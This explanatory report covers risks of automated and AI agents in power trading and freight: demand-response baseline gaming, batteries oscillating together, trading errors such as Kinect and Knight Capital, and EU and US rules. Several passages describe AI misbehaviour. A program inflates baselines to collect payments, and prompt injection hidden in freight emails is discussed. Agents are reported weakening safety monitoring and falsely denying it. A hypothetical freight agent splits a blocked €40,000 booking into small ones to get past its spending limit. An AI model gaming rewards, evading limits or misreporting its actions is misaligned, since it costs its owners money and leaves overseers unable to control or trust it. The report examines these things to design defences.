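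Suppose a home normally uses 1 kWh between 19:00 and 20:00 and cuts this to 0.4 kWh when asked. The service pays for a reduction of 0.6 kWh. If a program runs the heat pump and charges the battery at that hour on ordinary days, normal use might rise to 2 kWh, and the same 0.4 kWh would count as a reduction of 1.6 kWh. The program could learn to do this just by varying when it uses power, which is already its job, and measuring the rise in payments.

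The extra kilowatt-hour hardly matters to the grid in one home, but across 100,000 homes it adds 100 MW to the evening peak, which the service is meant to reduce.

Programs might also learn to exploit other programs. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising. A power-trading program that follows price trends could be manipulated in the same way. This possibility comes from financial research, and the Spanish cases remain better evidence of what companies have done.

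### When batteries respond to the same price

Agents can do harm together without raising prices or manipulating anything. Suppose the grid is 100 MW short and the operator publishes a high price to encourage batteries to discharge. One 10 MW battery that responds helps, but if 25 respond, they supply 250 MW and turn the shortage into a 150 MW surplus.

The operator now publishes a low price, and the batteries start to charge. Let x(n) be the gap after n rounds, with a shortage counted as positive, and let k be the number of megawatts by which batteries respond to each megawatt of the gap. Then:

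x(n+1) = (1 − k) × x(n)

| Combined response, k | Start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 MW short | 20 MW short | 4 MW short | 1 MW short |
| 1.5 | 100 MW short | 50 MW surplus | 25 MW short | 13 MW surplus |
| 2.5 | 100 MW short | 150 MW surplus | 225 MW short | 338 MW surplus |

When k is above 1, the batteries overshoot, causing the oscillation that the study of Belgium's balancing system described. When k is above 2, each swing is larger than the last. In practice, the swings would stop growing once every battery was running at full power, and the operator would use its reserves to limit them.

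The batteries can prevent this without communicating. If each one randomly responds only half the time, k falls from 2.5 to about 1.25. The 100 MW shortage becomes a surplus of about 25 MW, then a shortage of about 6 MW.

Energy bids in Australia rose from 5,000 a day in 2021 to 30,000 a day in 2025, mainly because of batteries, according to Modo Energy. Real batteries there change their bids at the same times. Eschenbaum measured how closely pairs of batteries did this, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. In July 2025 the market operator began to publish how much energy the batteries in each region held. The table shows the average score before and after that change.

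| Pair of batteries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same provider, same region | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Same provider, different regions | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Different providers, same region | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Batteries in the same region face the same weather and market prices, but their timing was almost unrelated unless they also shared a provider. Shared software therefore seems to explain most of the similarity in timing. It explains less of the similarity in their prices, which were also related between batteries with different providers.

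These batteries cannot overshoot as easily as the ones in the 25-battery example, because the Australian operator collects the bids, accepts only as much energy as it needs and tells each battery how much to deliver. Moving together is riskier where the operator publishes a price and lets each company decide how to respond.

The batteries' shared response can still cost consumers money, even if the average price stays the same. Suppose consumers use 100 MWh in a quiet hour at $60 per MWh and 200 MWh in a busy hour at $100, for a total of $26,000. If the batteries' response moves the prices to $40 and $120, the average is still $80, but consumers pay $28,000 because they use more power when it is expensive. Eschenbaum's theoretical model predicts this effect when fewer providers control more of the capacity, even if every program works only for its owner.

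Publishing the batteries' energy levels also had a benefit. Their bids followed how much energy they had left more closely, so they were more likely to save it for when the grid needed it most. AEMC's staff paper had recommended publishing as little as possible about competitors' ability to store energy, to make collusion harder. The Australian data give reasons both for and against publishing this information.

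### When every container goes to the same port

Freight agents can crowd a port in the same way. In the Hamburg example, rerouting a container costs €5,000 and a strike would cost €15,000, so rerouting lowers the expected cost if the chance of a strike is above 33%.

If many other companies reroute too, the rerouted containers may wait two extra days in Rotterdam. At €1,500 a day, this delay raises the cost of each rerouting to €8,000 and the break-even chance of a strike to 53%. If the chance of a strike is 40%, every agent that relies on today's waiting times will still reroute. Each company will then pay €2,000 more than the €6,000 that waiting would have cost on average.

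The best response is for only some of the containers to switch to Rotterdam. Suppose 600 containers are on their way to Hamburg, and the extra delay in Rotterdam grows steadily from zero to two days as more of them switch.

| Containers rerouted | Cost of each rerouting | Average total cost for all 600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | €3.60 million |
| 100 | €5,500 | €3.55 million |
| 200 | €6,000 | €3.60 million |
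| 600 | €8,000 | €4.80 million |

Rerouting 100 containers from Hamburg to Rotterdam is cheapest overall. But if the companies act separately, they will keep switching until 200 containers have moved, because until then each company still saves money by moving another one. If all the agents decide at once, without seeing one another's bookings, they may move all 600. These figures leave out the delay to cargo that was already going to Rotterdam, and any time saved by the remaining Hamburg containers if the queue there gets shorter.

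More accurate strike forecasts would not solve this, because every agent could correctly put the chance of a strike at 40% and still make the same choice. An agent also needs to estimate what the others will do. It could check how many bookings the port has received in the past hour, or reroute a few containers and look again before it moves the rest. A forwarder that acts for many shippers could divide their containers between routes, and would have good reason to send the most urgent ones first.

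People cause crowding as well. During the Hormuz crisis, carriers sent cargo to the same few ports, and containers waited for weeks. Agents could make this worse by rerouting cargo within minutes, before the first delays appear in the data, or reduce it if they notice the queue sooner than people would.

### What automated traders add

The opposing view is that more algorithms make a market work better. A wind company that is 5 MWh short can fill the gap more easily if many algorithms are ready to sell, which leaves a smaller imbalance for the grid operator. Traders told ACM, the Dutch regulator, that algorithms can improve prices and make it easier to find a buyer or seller, according to its *Use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly*. Some also mentioned volatility and manipulation.

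ACM reported these opinions without testing them. ACER lists similar benefits, including smaller gaps between buying and selling prices and fewer human errors, but takes much of its list from EU financial law. One test would compare the cost of an immediate 5 MWh purchase before and after automation. Another would compare the imbalances of companies that automate with those of similar companies that do not. Counting orders would be a weaker test because few of them may lead to a trade, as in Finland.

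Australia offers some indirect evidence. Wholesale electricity prices fell in every region of its main market in 2025, as battery capacity nearly tripled and more companies owned generation, according to the energy regulator's findings reported in RenewEconomy's *“Significant shift:” Batteries are capping electricity prices*. Kelly argues that bidding software made much of this competition possible, because it lets a small company run a battery without paying for a team of traders.

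More wind and solar power also lowered prices, so the fall was not all due to the software. The fall is also consistent with Eschenbaum's findings, since prices might have fallen slightly further if batteries with the same software had competed harder. Software helps more companies enter the market, but if most of them choose the same product, they may compete less than that many companies normally would.

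The choice of provider matters as much as the amount of automation. Fluence's software runs 63% of the battery capacity with a known provider in New South Wales, and Tesla's runs 59% in Queensland. In South Australia, seven providers share the market, and the largest has 29%.

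## How limits and human stops fail

Limits and human stops are meant to catch wrong orders, not the price increases that shared bidding software can cause while every program works as intended. Several well-documented cases of wrong orders come from ordinary trading software and human traders, and in most of them the company had a check that made no difference.

### The Finnish auction of November 2023

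On 23 November 2023, Kinect Energy, a Norwegian power company, sold 5,787 MW that it did not have, for every hour of the following day. It had offered the power in the day-ahead auction at −€500 per MWh, the lowest price allowed, which meant it was willing to pay buyers to take it. The offer equalled about half of Finland's expected generation, according to the Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023), the Finnish government's note on the case to other member states.

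The Finnish price was −€500 from 14:00 to midnight and averaged −€203.40 over the day, according to Argus Media's *Finland probes investigation into bidding error* (2023). Neither the weather nor demand explained this, since temperatures were below zero across the country and the wind was average.

Kinect first blamed an "internal system error", as Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* reported. It later told the Finnish energy regulator that a human error had multiplied a wind farm's production forecast by 1,000, according to Suomenmaa's *Onko tässä mennyt kilowatit ja megawatit sekaisin*. A stand-in for the usual trader then submitted the bid without knowing about the mistake. Kinect had meant to buy power that day.

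The published account leaves out exactly how the error arose, because Kinect treats this as a trade secret. Pekka Salomaa, a director at the Finnish energy industry's trade association, wondered whether someone had confused kilowatts with megawatts. Software may have carried the wrong number from the forecast to the bid, but nothing in Kinect's account suggests an algorithm decided to make the trade.

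### Why nothing stopped the bid

A person submitted this bid, so Kinect already had a form of sign-off. It more likely failed because the bid followed correctly from a forecast that the stand-in had no reason to doubt than because of overload or haste. An auction has one deadline that everyone knows in advance, so the stand-in was not working through hundreds of requests or racing other traders.

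A simple check on the forecast would have caught the error, because a wind farm cannot produce more than its turbines' combined capacity. Salomaa pointed out that all of Finland's wind turbines together had peaked at just under 6,000 MW that winter. A rough volume limit would also have worked. The Finnish government put the offer at about 100 times the normal size, so a limit of ten times the normal size would have blocked it without interfering on ordinary days. Any earlier volume checks were either missing or too loose, and Kinect says it has since introduced measures that keep faulty bids from reaching the market.

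The exchange had a price limit, but the bid was exactly at the limit and passed. According to the Finnish government, the power exchanges did not react during bidding or after the results came out, and they refused to correct the error. The Norwegian energy regulator later examined whether Nord Pool, the exchange that took the bid, had broken the EU's rules for day-ahead auctions. *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (Galloway, 2024) reports that it had not, which means the rules did not require the missing safeguard. Galloway also asked the exchange to keep strengthening its measures against such errors.

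Finland asked the European Commission to give exchanges both the power and the duty to correct obvious mistakes. There is a reasonable case against correcting them after the results are out, because other companies act on the results at once and a trader who regrets a bid could claim it was an error. Checking bids before the auction avoids both problems. For example, the exchange could hold any bid more than ten times larger than the company's recent ones until someone at the company confirms it. The stand-in might still have confirmed the bid, but only after seeing how unusual it was.

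### How Finland avoided a shortage

The auction result meant that Kinect might walk away from a sale it could not deliver, and that power plants might shut down because at −€500 they would have to pay to generate. Either could have left the country badly short of electricity for half a day. Low prices also encouraged people to use more, and consumption on the Friday rose to its highest level of the year.

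Fingrid, the Finnish grid operator, published a notice at 17:01 on the Thursday, hours after the auction had closed. In *A market participant on the electricity exchange has made an incorrect bid* (2023), it asked all companies to help by trading in the intraday and balancing markets. Nord Pool made the same appeal to its members in *Intraday regarding market results in Finland for the delivery day 24.11.2023* (2023). Fingrid also planned to buy power itself, according to Reuters' *Bidding error sees Finnish day-ahead power price tumble to -203.40 euros/MWh* (2023).

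The plants stayed available, and Kinect began buying power back that evening, eventually covering almost all of what it had sold. Sellers on the intraday market asked for about €70 to €80 per MWh, which allows a rough estimate of what the mistake cost.

| | Energy | Price per MWh | Cost to Kinect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold during the ten hours at the lowest price | 57,870 MWh | −€500 | €28.9 million |
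| Sold during the other 14 hours | 81,018 MWh | About €8 | −€0.7 million |
| Bought back | 138,888 MWh | About €75 | €10.4 million |
| **Total** | | | **About €39 million** |

Suomenmaa reports a loss of about €50 million. Imbalance charges or some purchases at higher prices could explain the difference. Once the auction result stood, no rescue could have avoided about €29 million of the loss.

The cost could have been far higher, because Kinect urgently needed a huge amount of power and sellers could have asked for close to the intraday market's technical maximum of about €10,000 per MWh. Buying everything back at that price would have cost €1.4 billion. The Finnish government credits the generators with not taking "unfair advantage of the situation".

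Agents might not have shown the same restraint. A program that planned a power plant's output from the auction price alone would have shut the plant down. One that also followed the intraday market would have kept it running, but if its only goal was profit, it would have had an incentive to ask for much more than €80. It also would not have responded to Fingrid's appeal without a way to receive such messages and rules for acting on them. A company that wants its agent to behave as the Finnish generators did has to set a maximum asking price for emergencies, or hand control to a person when the grid operator declares an emergency.

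On 11 December 2025, more than two years after the bid, the Finnish regulator decided that Kinect Energy Sweden AB had breached REMIT's ban on market manipulation. According to ACER's review of early 2026, the regulator asked the country's Market Court to impose a fine, and the decision was still open to appeal. Energy Trading Regulation's *REMIT Fine in Finland* (2026), a trade blog post, gives the proposed fine as €9.25 million. The post adds that regulators increasingly treat an erroneous order as possible manipulation, even though "manipulation" usually suggests intent.

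REMIT requires controls against erroneous orders in algorithmic trading. The requirement may not cover a bid that a person prepares and submits, although a thousandfold error does the same damage whether a person or an algorithm submits the bid.

### A shortage in Lithuania

In September 2022, Litgrid, the Lithuanian grid operator, placed an erroneous order, offering a large amount of electricity that it could not supply. For one hour, its sales on the intraday market were far from their usual level. The error left the Lithuanian system short of electricity, and the Baltic countries had to use more balancing energy at a higher price, according to Lithuania's energy regulator, NERC (2026). The regulator fined Litgrid €21,500.

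Finland had an evening to prepare because the mistake happened in an auction for the next day's power. Power sold on the intraday market may be due within the hour, which leaves other companies little time to help. The Lithuanian mistake came from the grid operator, which normally handles other companies' mistakes, so a grid operator's own orders need the same volume limits as a trading company's.

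### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, is the classic case of automated orders that nobody stopped in time. On 1 August 2012, its software was supposed to pass 212 small customer orders to the stock market. Instead, it sent millions of orders over 45 minutes and made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* from the SEC, an American financial regulator. That is about 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost $460 million, according to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

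Knight could have prevented the entire loss before the market opened. Customer orders for pre-market trading triggered automatic emails that pointed to the problem, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody reviewed them in time.

After the market opened, Knight kept sending orders while its technical staff looked for the fault. If the losses built up evenly, each minute cost about $10 million, and stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. Diagnosis can take any length of time, and the losses continue until it ends. It is still natural to look for the cause first, because stopping the system also means turning away customers whose orders are fine. A company can avoid this delay by deciding in advance that certain warning signs require an immediate stop, even if nobody yet knows what is wrong.

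Knight had preset limits on how much capital it could risk, but its risk-monitoring tool was not connected to the software that sent orders, so exceeding a limit did not stop the next order. The account that received the trades was not linked to automatic controls on the firm's total exposure either, according to Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error*. The limits could only have worked if a person had seen the figures, understood them and stopped the system by hand while it made 1,500 trades a second.

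The SEC also found that Knight had no adequate check just before orders reached the market, such as one comparing the orders leaving the system with those that had entered it. A program may legitimately split one order into hundreds of slices, so a large number of orders is weak evidence of a fault, but the slices should never add up to more shares than the customer wanted. This comparison would have been particularly useful because it needs no forecast or market price, so it can fail in fewer ways than a loss limit. The same check would work for a battery's trading program or for a freight agent that divides a shipment among several carriers.

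The SEC (2013) reported that Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, and it criticised the firm for not properly reviewing whether its controls worked. The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that firms need controls that halt a system when its own behaviour becomes abnormal.

A power exchange's limit on order rates would slow such a failure but not stop it. Nord Pool has proposed a ceiling of 50 order transactions a second at peak times, and at that rate a faulty program could still send 135,000 in 45 minutes. In that time, trading would also close for three 15-minute delivery periods, and the company could no longer offset its mistakes in those periods.

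Huge mistaken orders would still be possible without the software, because a person can place one with a single entry. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup entered sell orders worth $444 billion by mistake, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. Nasdaq Helsinki fined the bank €350,000. Manual orders therefore need a hard limit on their total value as much as automated ones do.

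### False positions, forged documents and hidden instructions

Kinect's bid went wrong because of a bad number near the start of the process, and an attacker could supply such a number deliberately. Freight agents are more exposed to this kind of attack than most trading programs because they rely on radio signals, documents and emails from outside the company.

Ship positions are one weak point. AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them, so a ship can broadcast a false position, and interference with satellite navigation can make an honest ship do the same. A tanker that fakes its position to hide where it loaded its oil also misleads any program that uses that position to estimate how busy a port is, even if the tanker isn't targeting freight companies.

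A speed check catches the crudest errors, such as a container ship appearing to move 100 nautical miles in an hour. A gradual error is much harder to detect. Suppose the ship carrying the machine parts to Hamburg travels at 16 knots, but its reported position moves at 18. Both speeds are plausible, yet after three days the ship appears to be 144 nautical miles, or nine hours, ahead of its true position. The agent may then leave the container on board because it expects the ship to unload before Friday's strike, a mistake that would cost €15,000 if the strike goes ahead. Comparing the position with port records or satellite images would help, because neither depends on the ship's transmitter.

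Forged documents could get around a freight agent's spending limits. Suppose the machine parts are worth €200,000, and a forged email, apparently from the factory, asks for delivery to a different warehouse. Changing the address might cost €50, and the company can change it back for free until the lorry arrives. Under the table of authority described earlier, which sorts actions by cost and reversibility, the agent could make the change alone. The table doesn't cover who will receive the goods, so the company could lose the whole shipment without the agent breaking any limit.

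Asking a person to approve an address change would help only if that person could verify the request. A language model can confirm that the reference number and company name match the booking, but a forger who has seen a genuine document can copy both. The company should instead confirm changes to addresses or bank details by calling a number it already has on file, or accept them only through a system that requires the customer to log in.

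Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. A model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so it may follow a command that someone has hidden in an email or document. For example, a message about a late lorry could contain a command, invisible to a human reader, to cancel other bookings.

A company can limit the damage from malicious messages by separating reading from acting. One model reads the outside text and can return only a few fixed fields, such as a port, a date and the expected length of a delay. A separate program uses those fields to choose an action and never receives the original message. A hidden command to cancel bookings has no effect, because no field can hold it. The attacker can still lie about the date, so the company needs a second source for any fact that would trigger an expensive or irreversible action.

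This separation makes the agent less flexible. A supplier's email may contain an important detail that fits none of the fields, such as a request to keep two containers together. The program should pass such messages to a person rather than discard the detail. If this happens too often, people will again have to read most of the messages.

### Agents that work around restrictions

Agents sometimes get past a restriction without an attacker's help. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News. That month, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

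The evidence is of two separate kinds. The errors at Kinect, Litgrid, Knight and Citigroup show real losses from wrong orders and weak controls, but they did not come from language models. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases show that an agent can treat a restriction as an obstacle. Those cases happened outside energy and freight, and they do not show how often this would happen on a trading desk or what it would cost.

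The risk depends heavily on the kind of software the company uses. An optimiser that schedules a battery cannot reinterpret its instructions, and a fixed rule for slicing orders cannot change its own limits. A learned policy may use a gap in a limit if doing so earned it a higher score in training, but it can still act only through the controls that engineers gave it. A language-model agent with access to email, a web browser and the company's files has many more ways to complete a task, and therefore more ways around a limit.

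Suppose an AI freight agent has to get 20 containers to a factory by Friday and needs approval to spend more than €5,000. The booking system blocks its €40,000 order for train space. If the limit applies to each booking, the agent could make 20 bookings of €2,000 instead. If it can send email, it could ask the railway to hold the space and confirm the price in writing, which may commit the company without an order passing through the booking system. The agent could do either without intending to deceive anyone, because it may treat the blocked order as a technical problem, as an employee in a hurry might.

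Preventing the agent from exceeding its budget is safer than telling it not to. The company can give the agent only one connection to the carrier and have that connection check the total cost of all bookings for the same disruption. The agent's account should not have permission to change the limits, the monitoring or the kill function. In power trading, the risk managers who set the limits should have a separate login, and the exchange connection should accept only orders that have passed the pre-trade controls.

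These measures reduce the flexibility that makes language-model agents useful. An agent that cannot send email cannot rebook freight with a small haulier that takes bookings only by email. As a compromise, the company could let the agent write the message but have separate software release it, after checking the recipient and looking for a price or a commitment. That software will sometimes miss an unusually worded commitment, so the company could also tell its carriers that only bookings with an authorised order number are valid.

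Because an agent can falsely deny what it did, as in OpenAI's case, a company investigating a problem should not rely on the agent's explanation or on a log the agent can edit. An exchange keeps its own record of every order, and a carrier of every booking. A program that compares those records with the agent's log each hour can find an order the agent did not report and trigger the kill function without the agent's involvement.

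## Who is answerable, and what regulators can see

When an agent's order does damage, the company using the agent is answerable, because a program cannot own money, hold a licence or pay a fine. In EU energy trading, the law sets out what that company must do beforehand. Freight has no comparable rules, so contracts mostly determine who pays for a bad rebooking.

### What Article 5a requires of a trading company

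REMIT originally had no rules on algorithms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (2024) added them as Article 5a, which applies to every company that uses algorithmic trading in wholesale energy markets. The examples in the right-hand column do not come from the law.

| Duty | What the company must have or do | Example for the 20 MWh battery |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Effective controls, suited to its business, that prevent erroneous orders | A check that rejects the order for 17,600 MWh |
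| Thresholds | Appropriate trading thresholds and limits | A daily loss limit of €2,000 |
| Capacity | Resilient systems that can handle the load | Software that keeps up with 200 order-book changes a second |
| Testing | Full testing of its trading systems | A replay of the frozen price feed on a test copy |
| Monitoring | Proper monitoring of those systems | A person on duty who receives the alerts |
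| Continuity | Arrangements for any failure of the systems | A simple controller, and a trader who can buy by hand |
| Notification | Tell the national regulator and ACER that it uses algorithmic trading | An entry in ACER's register |
| Records | Keep records for five years that let the regulator check compliance | Each version of the program, with its limits and test results |

The article does not require a person to approve orders. Its definition of algorithmic trading includes programs that run with no human intervention, so an agent may lawfully trade alone if the company's controls work. The article also gives no numbers and does not mention a kill function.

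The rules for financial markets are more specific because the European Commission wrote detailed technical standards for them. Reed Smith points out that REMIT gives nobody a mandate to do the same for Article 5a, and expects energy traders to use the financial standards as a benchmark. Without such standards for Article 5a, a small battery owner and a large utility can choose different limits, but the battery owner may not learn that a €50,000 loss limit is too high until a regulator objects.

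The definition is harder to apply when a person signs off on orders. A program that only advises a trader appears to fall outside it. But suppose an agent sets the price, quantity and time of every order, and a trader clicks "approve" 300 times an hour. The trader formally makes each decision, but the clicking is arguably no more than "limited human intervention". If regulators disagreed, a company could escape Article 5a by adding a review step that catches almost nothing.

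A company that trades with software bought from a supplier keeps the duties itself. For financial instruments, ESMA also expects a firm to be able to suspend a supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Article 5a does not say this, but an energy trader that needs its supplier's permission to stop a faulty program would struggle to argue that its controls are effective.

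The duty to keep records is hardest to meet for a program that learns. A program retrained every night goes through about 1,800 versions in five years. To explain a single sale, the company needs the version that made it, the data that version received and the limits in force that day. If the company uses a supplier's language model, the supplier may withdraw the old version, so the company should at least store the model's input and output.

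### How few companies have declared their algorithms

By early 2026, only 671 (3.2%) of the 21,169 companies in the European register of energy traders had declared that they use algorithmic trading. ACER contrasts this with the extensive use its analysts observe, and warns that a company that fails to declare its algorithmic trading may be breaching REMIT.

The share is less alarming when compared with the number of companies that trade on exchanges and similar platforms. In the first quarter of 2026 there were 2,812 of them, of which 1,655 traded intraday electricity. If all 671 companies were among the intraday traders, they would make up 41% of that group and 24% of the larger one. A few large companies could also account for most of the automated volume on EPEX SPOT. The register is therefore not enough to tell how many companies have broken the rule. Some may not realise that the rule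 applies to them, since it covers even the automatic slicing functions that exchanges offer.

From 29 October 2027, reports on standard power and gas contracts will include a code for the algorithm that placed or concluded the transaction. ACER will then be able to spot a company that reports a code but never declared an algorithm. It will also be able to group all the trades one program made, whereas it now has to infer which trades belong together from patterns in the orders.

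The code in the new field may reveal little about how the program reached its decision. In the earlier example, a language model misread an outage notice and an execution algorithm then sold the power too early. The field seems to call for the code of the execution algorithm, which worked correctly. Unless suppliers use common codes, the field also will not show that two rivals run the same software, which was the most important fact in the Australian case.

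Some companies also trade through another company's exchange account, which is called direct electronic access. ACER warns that the company responsible for the strategy may then differ from the one that owns the account. The account owner has to declare the arrangement in the register, but ACER has found companies filling in this part incorrectly. A regulator tracing a faulty order could therefore start with the wrong company.

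### How ACER is adapting its surveillance

ACER's software scans trading data and raises alerts. Analysts assess some of these by hand and others statistically. If the evidence looks suspicious, ACER notifies the national regulator, and it did so 25 times in the year to March 2026. National regulators then investigate and decide on fines, which came to just over €1.2 million across the EU in the same period.

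ACER announced in August 2026 that it was adapting this surveillance to the growth of algorithmic trading, partly through better data. The revised REMIT requires exchanges to supply their order-book data or give ACER access to the order book on request. ACER's order-to-trade ratio can also help it find companies that flood an exchange with orders.

Regulators seem likely to automate more of their market surveillance. ACER reports that 73% of the 70 people who voted at its 2026 workshop on REMIT agreed that algorithmic trading requires more automated surveillance, including the use of AI. The poll covered only people who chose to attend, and it did not measure how well such tools would work. Some other regulators already use AI to monitor companies' exposures and communications (Davis, 2026, *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*). The chairman of the CFTC, the American derivatives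 regulator, says his agency is building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*).

Exchanges and brokers also have to watch for abuse. Reports of suspicious behaviour doubled to 204 in 2025, but ACER found too much reliance on basic monitoring tools, according to *ACER WELCOMES NRAS’ REMIT ENFORCEMENT AND CALLS FOR TARGETED IMPROVEMENTS*, a notice on the website of VERT, the Lithuanian energy regulator.

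ACER also said it planned to begin its own cross-border investigations in the second half of 2026. Its investigators can inspect offices, take statements and demand information, but only national regulators can impose fines for a breach. These powers suit a market in which a company in one country can use a program supplied from a second country to trade in a third.

Surveillance and enforcement happen after the trade. The Finnish regulator ruled on Kinect's bid two years after the auction, far too late to help anyone who lost money that day. Surveillance may deter companies from neglecting their controls, but it cannot block an oversized bid the way a volume limit can.

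### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the original version of REMIT when it left the EU, so Article 5a does not apply there. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, published guidance on AI in 2025 that describes good practice in governance, risk management and staff skills. The guidance adds no legal duties, and companies remain answerable under their licences and the ban on market manipulation. Britain also inherited the EU's financial rules on algorithms, but these cover power and gas futures rather than short-term physical trading.

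The United States relies even more on general duties. According to Reed Smith, neither the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) nor the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, requires a licence for algorithmic trading. Companies are responsible for what their programs do, and regulators often add a charge of failure to supervise when a program breaks the rules.

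The CFTC requires futures exchanges to apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, have rules to prevent and limit disruptions, and promptly report serious ones. These controls still work when a trading company has neglected its own, although an exchange cannot tailor its limits to a particular battery. Some American futures exchanges already require traders to mark automated orders, which gives the exchanges some of the information that ACER will not receive until late 2027.

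### Manipulation that nobody intended

Suppose a program learns to flood the exchange with orders. Nobody told it to do this, and nobody noticed.

In the EU, a regulator could still prove manipulation, because REMIT mostly defines it by its effect. An order qualifies if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The 2024 revision names quote stuffing, or flooding a market with orders, as an example of what the definition should cover. A person's knowledge matters mainly when they spread false information or supply false figures for a price benchmark, and even then it is enough that they "ought to have known". Reed Smith confirms that neither the EU nor the British ban requires intent to manipulate.

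The Kinect decision, which is still open to appeal, suggests that regulators will use this power even when a company blames human error.

Intent matters in one part of the definition. A company that pushes a price to an artificial level can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. If a trader placed the order, an email might explain why. If an optimiser placed it, the company can rerun the calculation and show that the order was the cheapest way to cover a shortfall. For a learned policy, the only available reason may be that similar orders scored well in training, which is a poor defence if they scored well because they moved the price.

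American law requires regulators to prove more, including the accused's state of mind. To prove spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders, they must show an intent to cancel the order before it trades. To prove manipulation under FERC's rule, they must show intent or at least recklessness. Since a program has neither in the legal sense, regulators have to find a person who did, such as an engineer who knew that the program's reward encouraged it to flood the market with orders, or a trader who saw the pattern and let it continue. If nobody was checking the program's behavior, failure to supervise may be easier to prove.

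Criminal cases raise the same difficulty in Europe. Regulators meeting in November 2025 discussed algorithmic manipulation and the first referrals to prosecutors over energy products that count as financial instruments, according to Mondo Visione's *Algorithmic Trading Tops The Agenda Of The Financial And Energy Regulators’ Forum* (2025). EU law requires member states to criminalize market abuse only when it is serious and intentional. A company could therefore pay a fine for its agent's actions while no individual faces prosecution.

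Shared bidding software is even harder to fit into these laws. When the Australian batteries held energy back, their bids were genuine offers that sent no obviously false signal. The EU definition also covers people "acting in collaboration" to secure an artificial price, but battery owners who separately bought the same program may never have spoken to one another. Competition law is similarly limited because it generally requires an agreement or other coordination.

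### Does the EU AI Act cover these agents?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Programs that only trade power probably fall outside that category, as do most programs that schedule batteries.

*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, lists three conditions for the infrastructure category. The system must be a safety component. It must help to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, heat or water. The company using it must be a "critical entity", a status governments give to certain essential operators. A small battery company may well fail the third condition, whatever its software does.

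The first condition excludes most agents. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that only optimise performance or automate a task do not count. Under the draft guidelines, software that forecasts demand to optimise the grid is not a safety component, as long as separate systems handle safety. Software that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor stability or shutdown procedures does count.

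None of the examples in McCann FitzGerald's briefing is a trading or dispatch agent, so whether these agents are high-risk has to be inferred. A program that discharges a battery when the price is high optimises the battery's earnings. If a grid operator used the same program to keep a power line from overheating, its purpose would be protective and it could be high-risk.

According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk under the draft guidelines, so human involvement does not take it out of that class. A protective system that waits for human approval is therefore high-risk, even though a fully autonomous trading agent can fall outside the class.

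Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice faults, avoid trusting it too much, overrule its output and stop it safely. The article does not generally require them to approve each action, so supervision by exception could comply. Reed Smith wrote in 2024 that traders might in practice have to review a high-risk system's strategies and decisions regularly.

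The amendments postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament. A system in use by 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether nightly retraining would ever amount to a significant change.

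### Who pays when an agent rebooks freight wrongly

Suppose the agent in the Hamburg example misreads the union's statement, unloads the container in Rotterdam and books the train, but no strike takes place. The company has lost €5,000, including the cost of two days' delay, and wants to recover it from someone else.

Courts generally treat a booking that a company's software sends as the company's own. Under a uniform law that almost every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A model law that the United Nations published in 2024, for countries to adopt if they wish, attributes a system's actions to whoever uses it. It includes an optional exception for an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this.

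That exception would help with an absurd booking, such as €200,000 for a €2,000 train, but not with a plausible one. In a 2020 case, Singapore's highest court considered trades made by programs on a cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market price. The exchange had reversed the trades, arguing that they were an obvious mistake. The majority asked what the programmer on the winning side had known when he wrote the program. He had not expected to profit from other people's mistakes, so the contracts stood and the exchange was liable for reversing them. This test is harder to apply to learned policies than to fixed rules, because no programmer writes a learned policy's rules.

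If a forwarder runs the AI agent, then under the law of agency the forwarder is the shipper's agent and the software is only the forwarder's tool. Suppose the shipper allows the forwarder to spend €5,000, and the software spends €40,000 on a rail booking. The railway can usually hold the shipper to the booking if the shipper had given the railway reason to believe that the forwarder had authority to make it. The shipper then has to recover the excess from the forwarder, whose standard terms often cap its liability.

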